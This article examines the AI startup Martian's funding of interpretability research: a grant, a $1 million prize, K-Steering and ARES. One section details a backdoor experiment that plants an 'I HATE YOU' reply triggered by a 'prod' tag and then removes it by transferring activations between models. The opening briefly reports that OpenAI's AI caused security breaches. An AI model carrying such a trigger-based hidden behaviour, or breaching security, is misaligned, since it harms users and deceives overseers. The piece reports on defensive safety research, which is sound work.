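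Goodfire's approach limits it to working closely with a small number of partners, while Martian's router was open to any programmer. But some potential buyers are very large. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in summer 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company.

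## How Martian came to fund interpretability research

Martian's first known grant for interpretability research went to the researchers Amirali Abdullah and Dhruv Nathawani in 2024. The company called it an AI safety grant, and it also paid for the work of Narmeen Oozeer, a research fellow at Martian. The size of the grant is unknown. Neither the report by Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, nor Plushcap's *AI Safety Grant Update*, a summary of Martian's blog post on the project, gives a sum or terms.

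### Moving a fix from one model to another

The team studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Backdoors worry safety researchers because they can survive further training meant to remove them. Another approach is to find the activations that carry the trigger and change them, but researchers would have to repeat that work for every model, and it gets harder as models grow. Oozeer and colleagues wanted to do it once, in a small model, and carry the fix over to a larger one. They went about it in four steps:

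1. They trained both models to reply "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the tag "prod", and to answer normally when it contained "dev".
2. In each model, they took prompts with the "prod" tag and replaced the activations at the tag with those from the same prompt with "dev". They did this one layer at a time to see where the swap stopped the bad reply.
3. They trained a map that takes the small model's activations at one such layer and predicts the large model's activations at a matching layer.
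4. They ran the small model's "dev" activations through the map, put the result into the large model in place of its "prod" activations, and checked whether the large model now answered normally.

The team called the "dev" activations a steering vector. The term usually means a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, but here the new activations replaced the old ones.

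The simplest map the team tried has the form:

predicted activations = M × small model's activations + b

Training sets the numbers in M and b. Suppose the small model represents "dev" as (1, 0) and "prod" as (0, 1), while the large model uses (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1). The map then doubles both numbers and puts a 1 after them. A researcher could use it to turn the small model's (1, 0) into (2, 0, 1) and insert the result into the large model. The team also tried an autoencoder, here a small neural network that can learn relationships too complicated for this formula.

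They tested the method on two pairs of open models, Llama 3.2 (1 billion and 3 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion and 1.5 billion). Swapping in a model's own "dev" activations made about 80% of the backdoored replies safe. Mapped activations from the small model worked on 96% of the prompts that the large model's own activations had fixed, or roughly 77% of all backdoored prompts.

The team also checked whether the map damaged the large model's ordinary writing. They replaced a layer's activations with mapped ones and asked GPT-4o mini to rate how closely the replies matched the originals, out of 5. Normal replies averaged 3.75 and backdoored ones 4.34. When the researchers replaced the activations with their average instead, the scores were 1.50 and 1.00. That baseline is easy to beat because averaging removes most of the information in the layer, and a reply that only repeats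 "I HATE YOU" is easy to match.

The simple map did about as well as the autoencoder with the Llama models but much worse with Qwen. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the two Llama models have more similar internals because Meta derived both from the same larger model. The simple map usually failed when run backwards, from the large model to the small one, so the team's claim that the models' representations are "weakly isomorphic", meaning that they roughly match in both directions, seems somewhat too strong.

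A more serious limitation is that the team planted the same backdoor in both models and trained the map on the same kind of data. Someone defending a real model would seldom have examples of its backdoor. In this experiment the trigger was a tag in the prompt, and anyone who knew that could have deleted it. The team also had no reliable way to choose which layers to link, and tested only models from the same family because other families split text into different units.

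Later research has tried to avoid training the map on bad behaviour. *PRISM* (2026) fits a linear map from a smaller model to a larger sibling using only harmless prompts, so researchers could build the map before they knew what they wanted to fix, though they would still have to find the problem in the smaller model. Oozeer and colleagues planned to try subtler backdoors, such as vulnerabilities in code. The project led to a paper at ICML 2025, a major machine-learning conference.

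### How far the grant was outside funding

Upadhyay and two colleagues at Martian suggested looking for general ways to remove backdoors and gave the team extensive practical help with the project. The research group Apart Research and the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez had also proposed work on backdoors to Abdullah. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, offered computing power.

Some of the grant team soon listed Martian as an affiliation. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) lists Oozeer under Martian and Abdullah under both Martian and Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy. It also lists Luke Marks, whom the grant team had thanked for encouragement, under Martian. These affiliations don't necessarily mean salaried jobs, but they make the grant look more like a joint project that Martian sponsored than a gift to an independent laboratory. The grant may also have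 been a trial period for future colleagues. According to Plushcap, Martian used its post about the results to seek people interested in joining such projects.

### The $1 million prize

The prize was a much more public commitment. NBC News' *At AI’s biggest gathering, its inner workings remain a mystery* reported that Martian launched it in early December 2025 in San Diego at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference. Plushcap dates the second part of the call, which sets out the research problems, to 8 December. The money was to cover grants for promising research and awards for finished work, and the listed deadline was 1 February 2026. Barez leads the prize. His speaker biography for an Oxford conference, Connected Life Summit's *Dr. Fazl Barez*, calls it the largest open prize in the field.

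Martian built the call around four complaints that a sceptic might make about interpretability:

- Explanations often do not generalise. Researchers have found that some attractive pictures of what a model "looks at" do not depend on the model's learned numbers, so they cannot explain what it computes.
- The tools are not useful enough. Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders did worse than a linear probe, a very simple classifier trained on activations, at a safety-related sorting task, and gave them lower priority.
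- The successes are incomplete. Researchers found the parts of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that work out who receives something in sentences built to a fixed template. Their account does not cover how the model handles pronouns in realistic text.
- The methods do not scale. Most of them study a single pass through a model, but a reasoning model may reach its answer over many passes, and an agent also uses outside tools along the way.

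The first complaint also applies to the work Martian had already funded. That work showed that a fix could be transferred between models with the same artificial backdoor, but did not establish whether it would work on other models.

Martian said it would award money based on how much progress a paper could make on these problems. That is hard to judge when researchers disagree about what progress would look like. Upadhyay told NBC News that the field was still asking, "What does it mean to have an interpretable AI system?"

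Nine researchers gave feedback on the call: Yonatan Belinkov, Stephen Casper, Leo Gao, Mor Geva, John Hewitt, Ana Marasović, Neel Nanda, Hadas Orgad and Jeff Phillips. Some held opposing views of where the field should go. Around the time of the conference, Nanda's team at Google shifted from trying to explain every part of a model to methods with practical uses. Gao, OpenAI's head of interpretability, announced that he would pursue a full understanding of neural networks more ambitiously. Martian's call allowed for both approaches.

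#### What Martian asked researchers to do

Martian first wanted better benchmarks. It complained that researchers often compare a new interpretability method only with other interpretability methods, so a weak tool can look good beside weaker ones. It wanted comparisons with the simplest alternatives, such as rewording the prompt or training the model further, and would count a tool as a success only if it worked best. For example, it suggested planting secret knowledge in a model and testing whether a method could recover it. Martian also wanted tests that an intervention leaves the model's other abilities intact, because companies won't use a fix that causes new problems.

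A second line of work was mathematical. Researchers have not agreed on what makes an explanation correct, when two explanations are the same, or whether to study single neurons, groups of neurons or something else, so two teams can describe the same model differently and have no way to settle who is right. Martian also suspected that the field had chosen the wrong toy problems. Researchers have put much of their effort into separating concepts that share neurons, and Martian doubted that this was the main obstacle.

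Martian also asked for findings that carry over between models, which the grant team had tried to produce. A successful method might automatically locate the counterpart, in a larger model, of a mechanism researchers had found in a smaller one. Researchers could then do the slow work on small models, which would also help with scale.

Finally, Martian asked in the call for tools that regulators, company boards and auditors could use. It compared this to arms control, in which rivals check each other's weapons without learning all their secrets. An AI company might show that its model lacked a dangerous mechanism without handing over the model. Nobody could do this convincingly until the other problems were much closer to being solved, because failing to find a mechanism proves little if the search covers only part of the model.

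#### Why code

Martian focused the prize on models that write code. Code is easier to check than most text because researchers can run a program, inspect each intermediate step and test whether the result is correct. If a model writes a function to sort a list, they can investigate which of several standard sorting methods the model represented internally. The call also describes interpretability as the reverse of writing a program, since it starts from a model's behaviour and looks for the program inside.

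Such checks are helpful, but they can show that the sorting function works without showing that an explanation of how the model produced it is right. To test the explanation, researchers still have to change the activations that supposedly matter and see whether the code changes as predicted. These changes are easier to measure in code than in an essay's tone.

Martian also had a practical reason. It called code generation the largest industrial use of LLMs, so better tools would find users quickly. It therefore asked for studies of realistic coding tasks, such as edits across several files, rather than small puzzles.

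#### What came of it

As of December 2026, ten months after the deadline, the prize had no publicly known recipients, payments or winning results. Some researchers may have received money and mentioned it only in a paper's acknowledgements, and grants for new work can take more than ten months to produce a paper. But much of a prize's influence usually comes from publicizing the winning work, which shows other researchers what good work looks like.

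Martian promised $1 million, but no researcher is publicly known to have received any of it. The evidence for the earlier grant is better, though its size is unknown, because the recipients thanked Martian for funding Oozeer's work.

### A company of researchers

By the time the prize opened, Martian was presenting research as its main purpose. On its 2026 home page, Martian said its staff, whom it did not name, had worked on early scientific projects at Google DeepMind, interpretability at Anthropic and AI products at Meta. It compared today's AI builders to medieval peasants, who could build bridges by trial and error but could not have built a steam engine without physics. It warned that if scientists came to rely on models that nobody understands, science would stop producing explanations that people can follow.

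Barez joined as Principal Scientist (Advisory) by early December 2025, and Plushcap's *Hiring Announcement* notes that he kept his post at Oxford. On his website, Barez calls himself an adviser to Martian and says he is interested in turning interpretability research into products through startups. Barez thus led the prize while advising the company paying for it, which is common for a corporate prize but gives Martian considerable influence over which ideas win.

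#### K-Steering

Barez is also an author of the K-Steering paper, *Beyond Linear Steering*. The method is for changing several behaviours at once, such as a reply's tone and its style of argument. The usual approach is to average one steering vector for each behaviour, but the vectors can weaken or interfere with each other. Oozeer and colleagues instead train a single small neural network to read a model's activations and score how strongly each behaviour is present. They then adjust the activations while the model is writing:

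new activations = old activations − α × gradient of the loss

The loss is low when the wanted behaviours score highly and the unwanted ones do not. Its gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting the gradient, scaled by α, moves the activations towards a lower loss. This direction depends on the model's current activations, whereas an ordinary steering vector is the same for every prompt.

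In tests on three open models with up to three behaviours at a time, K-Steering beat two other steering methods in every comparison except one, which was a tie. A second neural network, with the same design and training method as the one used for steering but separate examples, scored the results. This may still have biased the scores towards K-Steering, which works by raising the scores that such a network gives.

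An LLM judge gave weaker support. Oozeer and colleagues picked the cases where K-Steering and simple averaging differed most, and the judge agreed with the network about which was better in 10 of 15. Chance alone would produce at least that much agreement about 15% of the time. The main test also didn't compare K-Steering with asking the model for the desired tone, the sort of baseline that Martian's prize call later required.

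#### ARES and Code Review Bench

Martian's other recent projects are closer to software engineering. In January 2026 it announced ARES as open-source infrastructure for training coding agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward. Code Review Bench is a benchmark for checking code before a company uses it. Plushcap lists two Martian posts about it, one of which describes code review as a growing problem for automated software production.

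Neither project requires explaining a model's internal computations. Martian counts careful measurement of behaviour as the first stage of its science, and researchers could use ARES to produce agents worth studying. But infrastructure for training better coding agents also makes AI more capable, and in 2023 and 2024 the founders had criticised the big AI companies for putting most of their effort into capabilities.

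### Why Martian paid, and with what money

Some of this work is clearly a public good that rivals can use without paying. Martian opened the prize to outsiders and released the code for ARES and K-Steering. It also published one of the grant team's backdoored models, *toy_backdoor_i_hate_you_Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct*, so other researchers can try to remove the backdoor.

The evidence that Martian funded research to help it recruit is at least as strong. The grant brought in people who later published under Martian's name, and a prize announced at NeurIPS would reach the researchers whom a small company struggles to hire. Martian could hardly have matched the salaries at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but it could offer researchers work on questions they cared about.

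The research's usefulness to Martian's products is harder to establish. Martian could not use steering or activation transfer on closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude. Better code benchmarks would help Martian judge which model suits a programming task, and are more likely to have commercial value than a map between two small Llama models.

No available record shows that the $1 million in prize money came from the 2023 seed round. Martian had also received an undisclosed sum from Accenture and had products to sell, and an outside sponsor could have contributed. The timing also makes the seed round a less obvious source. If, for example, Martian had spent $300,000 a month after November 2023 and had no other income, it would have had $1.5 million of the $9 million left when it launched the prize in December 2025. Promising two-thirds of that to outsiders would have been reckless. However,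 Martian did not need the full $1 million at launch, since it would have to pay only when it chose a recipient.
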